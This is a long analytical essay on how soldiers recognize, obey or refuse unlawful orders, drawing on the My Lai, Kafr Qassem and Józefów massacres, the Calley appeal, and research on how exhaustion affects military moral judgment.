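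Intelligence reports predicted that a veteran enemy battalion would be at My Lai and that all civilians would be gone. Medina testified that he told the men to burn the huts, kill the livestock, close the wells and destroy the crops. He said that when someone asked about killing women and children, he answered no and told the men to use common sense and shoot back at people who had weapons and tried to fight. Calley testified that Medina told them to kill every living thing and leave no Vietnamese behind them. Other witnesses gave some support to each version. Even Medina's version included orders that a lawyer might question, since anyone who still lived there would need the food and water.

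In November 1969 the Army told Lieutenant General William Peers to examine its first investigation of the killings, according to the Library of Congress' *Peers Inquiry*. Peers also looked into the orders and heard some testimony that supported Calley's version. The Nation's *The Untold Story of My Lai* quotes testimony that Medina said he had orders to kill everybody in the village, and reports that another company commander told squad leaders the same thing. Peers concluded that the orders led a significant number of Company C's soldiers to understand that only the enemy remained in the area and that they were to destroy the enemy.

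Medina may therefore never have explicitly told the men to kill women and children, and many of them could still have believed that anyone they met was a target. That belief would have been a mistake about the facts, of the kind Vallini associates with guiding orders, but it should have been hard to maintain the next morning.

### What Calley and his men did

Company C landed by helicopter on March 16. The company took no fire from the village, but Medina may have thought from radio traffic that the landing zone was under fire. The Peers report's section on the company's actions, reproduced by the website Famous Trials, suggests that any orders he gave in that belief may have acted as "a final release". Calley's platoon found only unarmed people who did not resist, some carrying infants, and gathered them in groups.

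At My Lai, Private Paul Meadlo was guarding 30 to 40 villagers when Lieutenant William Calley told him, "You know what to do," and left. Calley soon came back and asked why the villagers were still alive. Meadlo replied that he had not known Calley meant him to kill them. Both men then opened fire. Later they shot into a ditch holding another group, which Meadlo put at 75 to 100 people. At the ditch, Private James Dursi refused Calley's order to shoot, and Specialist Robert Maples refused to give up his machine gun. According to the Peers findings on the Famous Trials website, American troops killed at least 175 people and perhaps more than 400 across two hamlets, primarily because of the nature of the orders.

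Meadlo stood guard over the villagers and waited, so he probably had not taken Medina's briefing as an order to kill everyone. He obeyed Calley's order once Calley made it explicit, but the judgment does not record whether he thought it was lawful.

Calley testified that Medina radioed twice to ask what was delaying the platoon and ordered him to "waste" the villagers. Medina denied this. Calley said he obeyed because the Army had taught him obedience throughout his career. His lawyers added that he did not know the laws of war and honestly believed that no innocent civilians remained in the village.

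This last claim would not have made the order lawful. Even if all the villagers had been enemy fighters, killing them after they had been captured and had stopped resisting would still have been murder. Calley also admitted knowing that soldiers had to treat prisoners with respect. He agreed that the normal practice was to question villagers, release those who could account for themselves and send suspects away for further questioning. He could have thought the order lawful only if he believed that a captain could suspend these rules, or that they did not apply to people who were slowing his platoon down.

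The Peers report, which Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz (1976) published as a book, has a chapter on the units' training. Poor training might explain why some soldiers missed finer points of the law, but it would explain much less about Calley, who admitted knowing the rule on prisoners.

### What the court-martial had to decide

In March 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder. Its members, the military equivalent of a jury, sentenced him to life imprisonment, and the general who reviewed the case reduced the sentence to 20 years, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Calley v. Callaway* (1975).

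The trial judge ruled that any order to kill unresisting people in American custody was illegal. The members first had to decide whether Calley might have been acting on such an order. If so, they had to decide whether he actually knew it was unlawful, considering his rank, education, training, age and experience of earlier operations. If the prosecution had not proved that he knew, they had to decide whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known in the same circumstances.

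The members could therefore convict Calley because he had no such order, because he had one and knew it was unlawful, or because he did not know but should have. Their general verdict did not specify a reason. The best-known American conviction of a soldier who pleaded superior orders thus does not prove that he recognized the order as unlawful, or even that he received one.

### The argument for a lower standard

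On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that a soldier should lose the defense of superior orders only if the order's illegality was obvious to a person of "the commonest understanding", a phrase a federal court had used in 1867. They thought the ordinary-person standard was unjust to soldiers with less than ordinary understanding, who might face death for disobeying an order in wartime and an equally serious punishment for obeying it. An Army War College essay, which the court quoted, objected that a slow-witted soldier who honestly believes he must obey is guilty of negligence but is convicted of murder.

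The judges upheld the conviction by two votes to one, and each wrote a separate opinion. Judge Quinn thought the change of wording could not have helped Calley, because the law had to presume he knew these killings were forbidden, whatever his intelligence. Judge Duncan agreed with the result but rejected the presumption, because he considered Calley's knowledge a question of fact for the court members. Duncan conceded that any objective standard could be unjust to the least intelligent soldiers, but left it to lawmakers to choose a new one.

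Chief Judge Darden dissented. He would have allowed a conviction only if almost every member of the armed forces would have immediately recognized the order as unlawful, and if the accused should have done so given his age, rank, intelligence, experience and training. Darden thought the illegality might have been much less clear at the time than in hindsight. Calley's unit had previously taken sniper fire from behind after leaving villagers in its rear, and faulty intelligence had apparently led Calley to think the people of My Lai were enemies or their sympathizers.

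Quinn replied that counting rank and experience would hold Calley, an officer, to a higher standard than the ordinary person's. Darden's other condition, that almost every soldier would recognize the order as unlawful, raises a factual question, and a defense lawyer could offer a survey as evidence. The Massachusetts survey, in which 45 percent of troops marked shooting unarmed civilians as obviously unlawful, probably understates recognition, but it would still make "almost every" harder for a prosecutor to prove.

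### The curfew at Kafr Qassem

Kafr Qassem was an Arab village of just under 2,000 people inside Israel, near what was then the border with Jordan. Its residents lived under a nightly curfew that began at 10 p.m. Police normally detained people who broke it, and a court later tried them, according to Akevot, an Israeli research institute that publishes archival documents.

On October 29, 1956, the first day of the Suez war, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, an army brigade commander, ordered the curfew moved up to 5 p.m. The village of Kafr Qassem got half an hour's notice, and many of its laborers were working elsewhere. In less than an hour, Border Police under Shadmi's command killed 47 men, women and children who were on their way home.

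Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded the Border Police battalion, said he had raised this problem beforehand. Bilsky's *Kufr Qassem* quotes his testimony that he was ready to kill a guerrilla, but asked Shadmi about the civilian who came home without knowing of the curfew. By Malinki's account, Shadmi answered that he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them". CounterPunch (2008) reports that when Malinki then briefed his officers and they asked about women and children, he told them the curfew applied to everyone and repeated the Arabic phrase.

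Shadmi gave a fundamentally different account of the conversation. A commission appointed by Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion believed him but declined to give its reasons. Shadmi later testified that he had told subordinates to treat law-abiding Arabs courteously and that Malinki had misunderstood him. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* dismisses this as an excuse made up afterwards. A military court acquitted Shadmi of murder and imposed a token fine for changing the curfew without authority. After the verdict, he said he still felt no guilt, according to JTA's *Military Court Acquits Commander in Kafr Kassem Killings*.

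Medina and Calley disagreed in much the same way. In both cases the junior officer said he had received an order to kill, the senior officer denied giving it, and each had an obvious motive for his account. Malinki's instructions to his own officers are more certain, because men who disobeyed him later confirmed that he had urged them to shoot civilians. But the battalion may also have had contrary instructions. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases court documents from Kafr Kassem massacre* describes directives in the trial record to let returning residents into their homes after the curfew began. If the platoon commanders knew of these directives, they had a lawful alternative.

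### The officers who held fire

Lieutenant Gavriel Dahan's platoon carried out the killings in Kafr Qassem. At nearby Kafr Bara, Lieutenant Nimrod Lampert, 22, told his men to spare villagers who came back late. Binyamin Kol, the 25-year-old senior officer at Jaljulya, fired in the air and shouted at the returning workers to go home fast. Kol, a refugee from Nazi Germany, recalled that a policeman there had saved him with almost the same words during the Kristallnacht pogrom of 1938.

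The sources disagree about how many units obeyed. +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre* reports that only one of eight officers, Dahan, carried out the order. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* counts three units, two of which ignored it. Akevot also records one killing each in the villages of Taybeh and Tira, which neither count seems to include. An obedience rate of one in eight or one in three would be well below the rate in Milgram's standard experiment, but the comparison is weak because there were so few officers.

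The contrast between the villages is the closest either case comes to an experiment. Officers of the same battalion received the same instruction on the same afternoon and met the same kind of people, laborers who did not know about the new curfew. Judge Halevy's court cited the other commanders' disobedience when it rejected Dahan's claim that he had no choice. Their conduct also makes it harder to argue that no officer in Dahan's position could have recognized the order as unlawful.

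But the officers were not assigned to villages at random, and they differed in ways that could have affected their decisions. Probably few of them had a memory like Kol's. Dahan had mainly fought infiltrators, people who crossed the border illegally, and he wrote in a note for his lawyer that he hated Arabs because they were enemies. The villages may also have differed in how many people came home late and how closely senior officers were watching. Each officer decided for the men under him, so the comparison covers only a handful of officers and is little evidence of what the other policemen would have done on their own.

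The comparison also measures refusal, and the officers who refused may not have recognized anything that Dahan didn't. Lampert said it had been clear to him that the order was "effectively to murder people in cold blood", but he said this in 2008, 52 years later, after the trial had made the order Israel's standard example of manifest illegality. Kol testified soon after the massacre that he had felt "envious" of Dahan when he heard about the growing number of dead. Kol may have held fire out of pity and still suspected that Dahan was the better officer. Other officers evidently thought so, since they were angry with Lampert for not doing what they had done. He received telephone threats for two years after the trial.

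### What the men who obeyed believed

Halevy's court convicted eight of the eleven defendants in October 1958. It did not impose life imprisonment, mainly because none of them had initiated the order, according to Time's *Israel Day of Atonement*. Part of the testimony remained secret until 2022.

The clearest statement from someone who said he had not seen a problem with the order at the time came from Chaim Levy, who commanded the company responsible for the area around Kafr Qassem. *Transcripts of Kafr Qasem massacre trial revealed* (Aderet, 2022) reports that Levy agreed in court that a person can violate a curfew only if they know about it. A lawyer then asked how he could accept an order to kill people who did not know. Levy replied that he had been given such an order, and added, "Today I find this unreasonable. At the time, I thought it was reasonable." He was not one of the eleven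 defendants, so he had less need of this excuse than they did, although he might have worried about being charged later.

But Levy may have meant by "reasonable" that the order served a purpose. He connected the shootings with a hope that frightened Arabs would leave for Jordan. Other witnesses testified that the aim was to leave a few dead in each village so that the rest would flee or become as docile as "innocent sheep". Segev (2022), in *Israeli Soldiers in 1956 Kafr Qasem Massacre*, concludes from the transcripts that the killers believed they were doing something necessary, in the spirit of their commanders, rather than impassively obeying orders. If so, they resembled Haslam and Reicher's engaged followers, who do harm for a cause they believe in. Shalom Ofer, one of the convicted squad commanders, later said instead that they had acted automatically, without thinking.

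Mistaken identity is a poor explanation for these killings. Some defendants stressed how hard it was to tell citizens from infiltrators, and Malinki asked in court who could guarantee that a pregnant woman was not a guerrilla hiding something. But Saleh Khalil Issa, a farm worker who survived, told CounterPunch that the commander at the checkpoint asked his group where they were from. They answered "Kafr Qassem", which could have shown that they were villagers going home, but he ordered his men to cut them down.

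One defendant, whom Bilsky quotes without naming, gave an account that suggests he recognized the order was unlawful. He said that he had stopped a truck to get the people on it into the village and that he opened fire when they started to run. Halevy rejected the claim that they ran, calling it a lie. Malinki's order covered everyone who was out after five, running or not, so the defendant did not need this detail to show that he had obeyed. He may have added it because he understood that shooting people who stood still was indefensible, though he could have realized this only after the killings.

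The same doubt applies to Medina's conduct after My Lai. According to the Peers findings on Famous Trials, he told his men not to talk about the killings and gave false reports of how many civilians had died and how. A commander who hides deaths knows they will get someone into trouble, but he may not have thought of that when he gave his orders.

Most of the testimony is biased toward claims of ignorance, because a defendant who admits knowing that an order was unlawful gives up the defense of superior orders. The Israeli military police took their first statements without warning the men that they might face charges, so those statements may be less distorted. But the men knew how many people they had killed and could have guessed that charges were possible. Dahan had given a statement even earlier, on the night of the massacre, but Levy took it on Malinki's instructions, and both Levy and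 Malinki had reason to defend their own conduct.

Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Calley's admission about prisoners is one, and it makes ignorance of the rule unlikely, though he may have thought an order overrode it. Malinki comes closest to having seen that an order was wrong and complied anyway, because by his own account he asked about the innocent villagers and then passed the order on. But his account also shifted blame to Shadmi, so it was not purely against his interest. Levy is the most plausible example of someone who failed to see that an order was unlawful. The evidence is too thin to say whether the privates and policemen who did much of the shooting also failed to see this or saw it and fired anyway.

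## Soldiers who refused, intervened or reported

A soldier who refused an unlawful order can freely admit that he recognized it as unlawful, unlike the defendants in the My Lai and Kafr Qassem trials. Refusers' accounts are therefore better evidence of how soldiers recognize unlawful orders, though some men may have embellished theirs over the years. At My Lai, a few soldiers refused to shoot, a helicopter crew intervened, and a veteran who had not been there reported the killings a year later.

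### The men who would not fire

The military court that first reviewed Calley's conviction found that many soldiers stood by during the massacre and a few "affirmatively refused" to harm the villagers (judgment reprinted in Goldstein and colleagues). In *Not Just Following Orders*, a history of how American troops avoided and reported atrocities in Vietnam, Levesque (2014) estimates that 13 to 18 of the company's roughly 105 men raped and killed villagers. Most of the others killed livestock, destroyed wells or burned houses. There is no sign that most of them received a direct order to shoot a captive, so they can't be counted as refusers just because they didn't kill anyone.

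The men Calley ordered to kill villagers responded in different ways. James Dursi had helped push villagers into the ditch but would not fire at them. Specialist Ronald Grzesik refused an order to "finish them off". Private Dennis Conti was standing with Paul Meadlo when Calley told them to shoot, but he watched the tree line instead. Conti may have had an excuse because he was carrying a grenade launcher, a poor weapon at ten feet.

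Harry Stanley was assistant gunner to Robert Maples, who refused to give up his machine gun. According to Levesque, Calley jammed a rifle into Stanley's stomach and threatened to kill him, and Stanley drew his pistol. *Responsibilities of Soldiers*, a National History Day student project, quotes a statement in which the only threat Stanley mentions is court-martial. He says he told Calley that an order to shoot innocent people was "not an order, that's craziness to me".

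Of these men, only Michael Bernhardt, quoted in the same project, used legal language: "I didn't think this was a lawful order." Stanley came close, since he thought the order had no authority over him. Dursi testified that he "couldn't go through with it" because the victims were defenseless. He may have acted out of revulsion rather than a judgment about the law, although Judge Halevy's black-flag test treats revulsion as a sign of illegality.

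Meadlo's conduct is harder to interpret. After firing three magazines into the first group, he began to cry and tried to hand his rifle to Conti, saying, "I'm not doing it. Let him do it." But he fired again at the ditch. He told the Peers inquiry that he had not known he could refuse an illegal order and thought Calley might execute him on the spot. If so, he may have recognized that the killing was wrong without knowing that the law allowed him to refuse.

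Some men who refused an order harmed villagers at other times that day. Dursi had earlier fired at a fleeing figure and killed a young woman and her baby. Levesque also records that Conti tried to sexually assault a villager.

None of the infantrymen intervened to stop the massacre or reported it afterwards. Dennis Bunning had previously stopped other soldiers from raping women, until five of them threatened to kill him. Many of the men did not know that regulations required them to report war crimes. Captain Medina had also told some of them that an investigation was coming. Dursi waited for that investigation because his only alternative was to complain to the officers who had taken part.

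### In the air, and a year later

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter over the village. He could see many bodies and heavy American fire, but no enemy. Even so, he did not immediately realize what was happening. His crew dropped colored smoke beside wounded villagers so that medics could find them. He concluded that Americans were killing the villagers when he saw Medina walk up to a wounded woman and shoot her.

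Thompson had not been ordered to kill anyone, so he was not refusing an order when he intervened. He landed near a bunker where villagers were hiding and told his door gunner, Larry Colburn, to shoot the American infantry if they fired on the villagers. Calley said the only way to get the villagers out was with a grenade. Thompson instead persuaded the crews of the gunships flying with him to land and evacuate about a dozen people. He then reported the killings to his commander, Major Fred Watke, and later to the brigade commander and a chaplain.

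His complaint probably saved lives, because the task force commander called a ceasefire when he heard of it. But the complaint did not lead to a proper investigation. Watke thought the pilots were exaggerating, and the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, wrote a two-page memo that blamed artillery and gunships for about 20 civilian deaths, according to ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*. That explanation was false, according to the Peers findings reproduced by Famous Trials. Thompson heard nothing more and assumed the Army was investigating.

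Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who intervened at My Lai, had a wider view than the men on the ground, an armed crew and a commander outside the company, and he would not have to patrol with Calley's men the next day. But being an outsider was not enough to make a man intervene or report. Ron Haeberle, an Army photographer, and Jay Roberts, an Army journalist, belonged to the brigade's information office and saw some of the killings. Haeberle photographed the victims with his own camera. Neither man reported what he had seen, and Roberts wrote the victory story his superiors wanted. Both feared retaliation, and Haeberle also thought nobody would believe him.

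Ronald Ridenhour first heard of the My Lai massacre in late April 1968 from a friend who had been there. He was "at first disbelieving", according to TIME, but spent the rest of his tour questioning other witnesses. One of them, Bernhardt, promised to tell the truth if anyone investigated. Most of the friends and relatives Ridenhour consulted advised him to drop the matter, but he was by then a civilian, with no commander who could punish him, and had spent months gathering evidence. On March 29, 1969, he wrote to President Nixon, the defense secretary and members of Congress, according to The Ridenhour Prizes.

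| Person | Position | What he recognized | What he did at the time | Reported it unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Dursi | Calley's platoon | The victims were defenseless | Refused to fire | No |
| Harry Stanley | Calley's platoon | The order had no authority | Refused openly | No |
| Dennis Conti | Calley's platoon | Unclear | Avoided firing | No |
| Michael Bernhardt | Same company | The order was unlawful | Refused | No, but agreed to support Ridenhour |
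| Hugh Thompson | Pilot overhead | Americans were killing unarmed people | Intervened | Yes, the same day |
| Ron Haeberle | Photographer from outside the company | He had seen something horrible | Took photographs | No |
| Ronald Ridenhour | Absent | A massacre had taken place, from friends' accounts | – | Yes, a year later |

### The commander's offer at Józefów

The refusers at My Lai had to defy an armed officer, but at Józefów, in occupied Poland, the commander himself offered to excuse his men from taking part. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, mostly drafted workers and clerks from Hamburg, with an average age of 39. Their orders were to send the young Jewish men to a labor camp and shoot about 1,500 women, children and elderly people. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the massacre of July 13, 1942, from interrogations of 210 of the battalion's men in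 the 1960s and early 1970s.

One lieutenant heard about the plan the day before and said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He was told to escort the laborers instead. At dawn Major Wilhelm Trapp, in tears, told the battalion that he disliked the orders, and that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man did. When his captain started to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men stepped forward. The men who stepped out made up 2 or 3 percent of the battalion, but Trapp had made the offer only to the older men.

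More men avoided the shooting as the day went on. A captain refused several who asked for other work, but others asked a sergeant, who put them on guard duty. Some stayed near the trucks and looked busy. Others shot past their victims or asked to stop after their first killing. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning estimated that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting. Many more men therefore refused in some way than stepped out at dawn.

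It is less clear how many thought the order was wrong. Trapp's offer allowed a man to decline without judging the order, and one policeman who asked to be excused said only that he was "very weak". Two men who did not shoot explained that they had businesses at home and did not need promotion. One of them was the lieutenant, who added that he had known many Jews through his work.

One of the men who did shoot later said, "I was cowardly," which suggests that he had recognized the wrong and complied anyway. Another said he had not thought about it at the time and only years later began to consider that it had not been right. Most denied having had a choice and claimed that they had not heard Trapp's offer or could not remember it.

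Browning emphasizes conformity and careerism, and cites the men's bitterness and heavy drinking as evidence that they did not kill out of conviction. He leaves the role of antisemitism open because the interrogators rarely asked about it and the policemen rarely mentioned it. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, using many of the same records, argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that few men accepted the offer because most shared a murderous German antisemitism and thought the killing was just. He distrusted their claims of reluctance, which could have helped them in court, and attributed their distress to the gore.

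If Goldhagen is right, most of the policemen failed to recognize the wrong, while on Browning's account many may have recognized it and shot anyway. The drinking fits both explanations. Browning's evidence about the following months gives Goldhagen some support, because the policemen later spoke with detachment about guarding ghettos while others forced Jews onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. They seem to have objected more to shooting people at close range than to the killing itself. But indifference to the victims would also explain this, without the fierce hatred Goldhagen describes.

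### What refusing and reporting cost

Refusing at Józefów brought little punishment. Trapp protected the lieutenant, who was recalled to Hamburg and promoted. Another man who had not joined the shooters got extra guard duty and no promotion. The officers mostly left such men out of later killings, although one vengeful officer put a man on a firing squad because the man had not yet shot anyone.

At My Lai, the punishment was mostly informal. Medina told Bernhardt to keep his mouth shut and refused him transfers, and Bernhardt was given the most dangerous duties. Calley had good reason not to court-martial Stanley, because a trial would have revealed the order. The chaplain who had passed on Thompson's report left the Army, disillusioned. Thompson and his crew did not receive the Soldier's Medal until 1998.

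American soldiers have faced harsher legal consequences for refusing orders whose illegality was debatable. Sergeant Kevin Benderman refused to deploy to Iraq in 2005 and spent 15 months in prison, according to *Military refusers and the invocation of conscience* (2019). Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal, but he was not allowed to argue this in his defense, according to War on the Rocks.

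Goldstein and colleagues argue that armies should reward justified disobedience as they reward other acts of courage, and should punish those who give unlawful orders. The Army did little of either after My Lai. The Peers report listed 30 people involved in the massacre or its cover-up, but by November 1974 courts-martial had convicted only Calley.

### Research on disobedience

*Breaking the Chain of Command* (2021), by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, examines how and why soldiers disobey illegal orders for reasons of conscience. It covers two cases, My Lai and the East German orders to fire on people fleeing to the West. The study distinguishes direct from indirect disobedience and considers three levels of influence: the wider conflict and the military, the soldier's superior and comrades, and the soldier's own thinking and experience. Together these affect how far a soldier disengages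 morally from the act.

Carpenter and Santoso (2025), in *Just follow orders or obey the law?*, summarize Whitehead's findings that when some troops disobey, even indirectly, others find it easier to do the same, and that refusers are most effective when they act openly. The first finding fits Józefów, where ten or twelve men followed the one who stepped out. The second fits My Lai less well. Stanley and Maples refused openly, but the killing at the ditch continued. Thompson's open challenge worked better, but he had the support of a helicopter and a machine gun. These two cases can suggest how disobedience works, but they can't show how often soldiers disobey.

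In a survey of Vietnam veterans by Ellen Frey-Wouters and Robert Laufer, cited by Levesque, 22 percent had witnessed abusive violence and another 9 percent admitted taking part. Of the witnesses, 26 percent believed they should have intervened but felt it was pointless, and 14 percent tried to stop the abuse without success. At least 40 percent of the witnesses therefore seem to have recognized that something was wrong, and others may have too. The questions were about abuse of any kind, not about orders.

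Levesque finds that soldiers who still trusted the Army reported atrocities to their superiors, while others went to Congress, the press or the antiwar movement as their trust declined. He cites a count in which 79 percent of American war-crimes allegations were made after September 1969. My Lai became public shortly after that month. This suggests that the number of reports depends heavily on whether witnesses expect anyone to listen.

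### Traits said to distinguish refusers

Historians know of few soldiers who refused, and they know of most of them because of a famous massacre or a later trial. A soldier who evades an order by looking busy or aiming to miss usually leaves no record, and if a refusal prevents an atrocity, there may be nothing to investigate. At My Lai, however, the record may overstate refusal among the men who received direct orders, because refusers could testify safely, whereas Meadlo, who had obeyed, testified only after he was granted immunity.

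Studying refusers alone is also misleading. Religion would not explain refusal if eight in ten refusers were religious and so were eight in ten of the men who obeyed. The theologian Rives Duncan's study of My Lai, as Levesque summarizes it, attributes refusal partly to strong faith or regular Sunday school attendance, but many of the men who fired had presumably attended Sunday school too.

Redgwell, Beadle and Robson (2023), in *Virtuous Leadership in Combat*, studied how British infantry leaders who had fought in Afghanistan saw themselves. They describe moral decisions that conflicted with both the leaders' orders and their earlier socialization. If those accounts are accurate, soldiers can develop the necessary judgment after they join, not only through their upbringing, but people tend to remember their own decisions generously. Lang (2006), in *The Psychology of Military Massacre*,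 a study of Nanking and My Lai, concludes that the ability to take responsibility is not limited to one type of personality, and puts more weight on the social setting.

Being outside the unit seems to help soldiers intervene and report more than it helps them refuse. Thompson and Ridenhour were both from outside the company, but Dursi and Stanley refused as members of Calley's platoon. Being far from the victims probably makes soldiers less likely to object. Levesque points out that most pilots and artillerymen did not see what their attacks did to civilians and so had less reason to question them.

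Rank may make refusal easier, as it perhaps did for the lieutenant at Józefów and the officers who held fire near Kafr Qassem. But the known refusers at My Lai were all enlisted men, and officers of similar rank can respond differently to the same order. *Ordinary Soldiers* (2016), a case study for American military training, describes three German company commanders whose superior ordered them to kill civilians in 1941. One refused, one obeyed at once, and one asked for the order in writing and then had his company carry it out. The third man's request suggests he had recognized a problem and wanted someone else to take responsibility.

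The value of an ally has better support, because Milgram's experiments also found that people refuse more readily when their peers do. When Calley aimed his rifle at Maples, other soldiers stepped between them. Thompson asked his crew whether they were with him before he landed, and the gunship pilots followed because they respected him. Offering people a way out also helps, but less than one might hope. Most of the policemen at Józefów did not accept the offer, perhaps because they had to decide within moments and in front of their comrades. Several asked to be excused later, in private or after they had experienced the shooting.

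Legal knowledge appears to have mattered little in these massacres. Stanley could see without legal advice that the order was wrong, and Thompson said that killing civilians was not "his idea of being an American soldier". Meadlo might have benefited from knowing that he could refuse, but that is a simpler lesson than how to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. All these orders were to kill unarmed people at close range, so the cases can't show whether legal training would help with orders whose legality is less obvious, such as those for airstrikes.

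## How combat and exhaustion weaken legal judgment

Company C attacked My Lai the day after a memorial service for men it had lost. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who worked with Vietnam veterans in the early 1970s, thought circumstances like these explained massacres better than the soldiers' character did. They could make it harder for soldiers to recognize an unlawful order, or harder to refuse one they have recognized. Experiments on tired cadets give some evidence that exhaustion weakens recognition, while killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan look more like failures to refuse.

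### The atrocity-producing situation

In The Nation's *Conditions of Atrocity*, Lifton applies the term "atrocity-producing situation" to both My Lai and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. In such a situation, military and psychological pressures make it possible for ordinary people to commit atrocities regularly. In Vietnam, these pressures included free-fire zones, where the military encouraged soldiers to shoot at virtually anyone, and body counts, which blurred the distinction between fighters and civilians and made commanders compete for the best figures.

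Guernica's *Anything That Moves* traces the body count to the Korean War in 1951. In Vietnam, a high count was crucial to an officer's promotion. Many senior officers set "production quotas" for their units, which gave officers little reason to ask whether a dead villager had been a fighter.

Lifton puts more weight on emotion in *Haditha*, an Editor & Publisher piece about the killing of Iraqi civilians in that town. He describes soldiers who were angry and grieving for friends killed by an enemy they could not see, and who were desperate to identify someone as that enemy.

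Suppose a mine kills a rifleman's friend. The rifleman never sees who laid it, and the only people within reach are villagers. He is in a free-fire zone, so his army already treats them as targets. When he shoots one, his officers add the death to their body count. After a few weeks of this, killing villagers may seem like a normal part of his job.

Free-fire zones and body counts would mainly make it harder for a soldier to recognize an unlawful order, because an order to fire on villagers would resemble the orders he receives every day. Grief and anger make moral disengagement easier and would mainly weaken his will to refuse, though they may also make him more likely to see villagers as the enemy.

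### Why most units do not commit atrocities

Most units that fight in such conditions do not massacre anyone, which suggests that something else, such as leadership, makes the difference. At Kafr Qassem and the villages around it, officers of one battalion received the same order and acted on it differently. Bell found that American units did less violence to civilians when their officers had more intensive training in restraint. According to the ICRC, this held even after Bell accounted for how capable the officers were as combat leaders. This is good evidence that leadership matters, unless the better-trained officers happened to serve in easier places.

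But the objection does not refute Lifton, who says only that ordinary people *can* commit atrocities in these situations. If conditions raised the share of patrols that commit atrocities from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, atrocities would be ten times as common, but 99 patrols in a hundred would still commit none.

The military expert David Kilcullen told the ICRC that a unit's leader should repeat the rules on restraint as soon as possible after a member is killed or wounded, and that a debriefing by an army psychologist does not have the same effect. His advice depends on Lifton being right about the danger of grief, and on commanders being able to reduce that danger.

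### Cadets without food or sleep

During a week-long exercise, instructors at Australia's Royal Military College deprived cadets of food and sleep, then tried to enlist them in simulated unethical and unlawful acts. Many went along, according to the ICRC, which gives no figures. Later, in the classroom, instructors played anonymized recordings of the cadets' behavior. The cadets were shocked, and said the experience had taught them more than any other about the need for a strong moral compass before battle.

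Their shock suggests that they held the right standards when rested. During the exercise, some cadets may not have noticed that they were doing wrong, while others may have noticed but been too tired to argue with an instructor. The ICRC attributes the result to fatigue and stress, but it describes no comparison with rested cadets. The cadets may also have gone along because the instructor had authority, as well-rested volunteers did in Milgram's experiments, or because they knew the exercise was not real.

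One of the college's current exercises, Shaggy Ridge, puts cadets through 17 scenarios in 96 hours with little food or sleep (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). Some involve ethical dilemmas.

Larsen's 2001 experiment tested whether exhausted Norwegian cadets would respond to a change in the facts. The cadets were under orders to fire at targets, but live people had taken the targets' place, so an order that had seemed harmless should no longer have been carried out. To hold fire, a cadet had to notice the people, understand what their presence meant and abandon the plan. A cadet who fired might not have noticed them, or he might have seen them but trusted the instructors to have made the exercise safe, much as some of Milgram's volunteers doubted that the shocks were harmful.

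Tired people seem to be especially bad at adjusting when a situation changes. *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), a review of earlier research, reports that a short period without sleep leaves complex, rule-based tasks unaffected but impairs decisions that involve the unexpected or require people to revise a plan. If so, a tired soldier may still know that prisoners are protected but be slow to notice that the man in front of him has just surrendered.

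### Sleep loss and the ability to see a moral problem

The best evidence that exhaustion weakens recognition comes from the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, tested 62 first-year officer cadets in a ship simulator, once when rested and once after five days on about two and a half hours' sleep a day. Half did the rested session first. Each time, the cadets had 20 minutes to plan after a mission briefing, then ten minutes to write down every tactical and moral problem that might arise.

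Three experts, who did not know which cadets were tired, sorted the answers. They counted an answer as moral if it concerned matters such as distinguishing fighters from civilians, proportionality, minimum force or the treatment of prisoners. They also rated how likely each problem was and how serious it would be.

| Average per cadet | Rested | Sleep-deprived | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
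| Moral problems listed | 2.96 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Tactical problems listed | 4.70 | 3.51 | Yes |
| Average importance of the moral problems | 5.15 | 4.48 | No |
| Average importance of the tactical problems | 5.01 | 4.40 | No |

The tired cadets listed about a third fewer moral problems and a quarter fewer tactical ones. These drops are similar enough to suggest that exhaustion made the cadets worse at foreseeing problems in general, not moral problems in particular. They may also have listed fewer problems simply because they were too tired to write as much.

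Olsen and colleagues had expected the average importance of the problems to fall too. They suggest that training had made the most obvious problems, such as how to reduce harm to civilians, come to mind almost automatically. If they are right, exhaustion should impair recognition of a manifestly unlawful order less than recognition of one whose illegality depends on details. But the cadets were predicting problems in a mission and did not judge any unlawful orders.

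In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers* (Olsen, Pallesen and Eid, 2010), 71 cadets from the same academy and its army counterpart judged five dilemmas both when rested and when short of sleep. Sleep loss severely impaired their ability to reason from moral principles, and they relied much more on rules. This could help a soldier who receives an unlawful order if he applies the rule that prisoners are protected, but hinder him if he applies the rule that subordinates obey.

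After losing sleep, the 24 cadets who had reasoned most from principle when rested lost much of that ability and became more self-interested and more rule-bound. The 23 who had reasoned least from principle showed no change. Part of this difference may be a statistical artifact, because people chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower on another test even if nothing has happened to them. Low scorers should likewise have improved, so sleep loss may have held them back too.

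Ordinary tiredness appears to do less harm. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* studied people on a much milder schedule than the cadets'. Those working at night showed the same shift from principles toward rules, but their principled reasoning fell considerably less.

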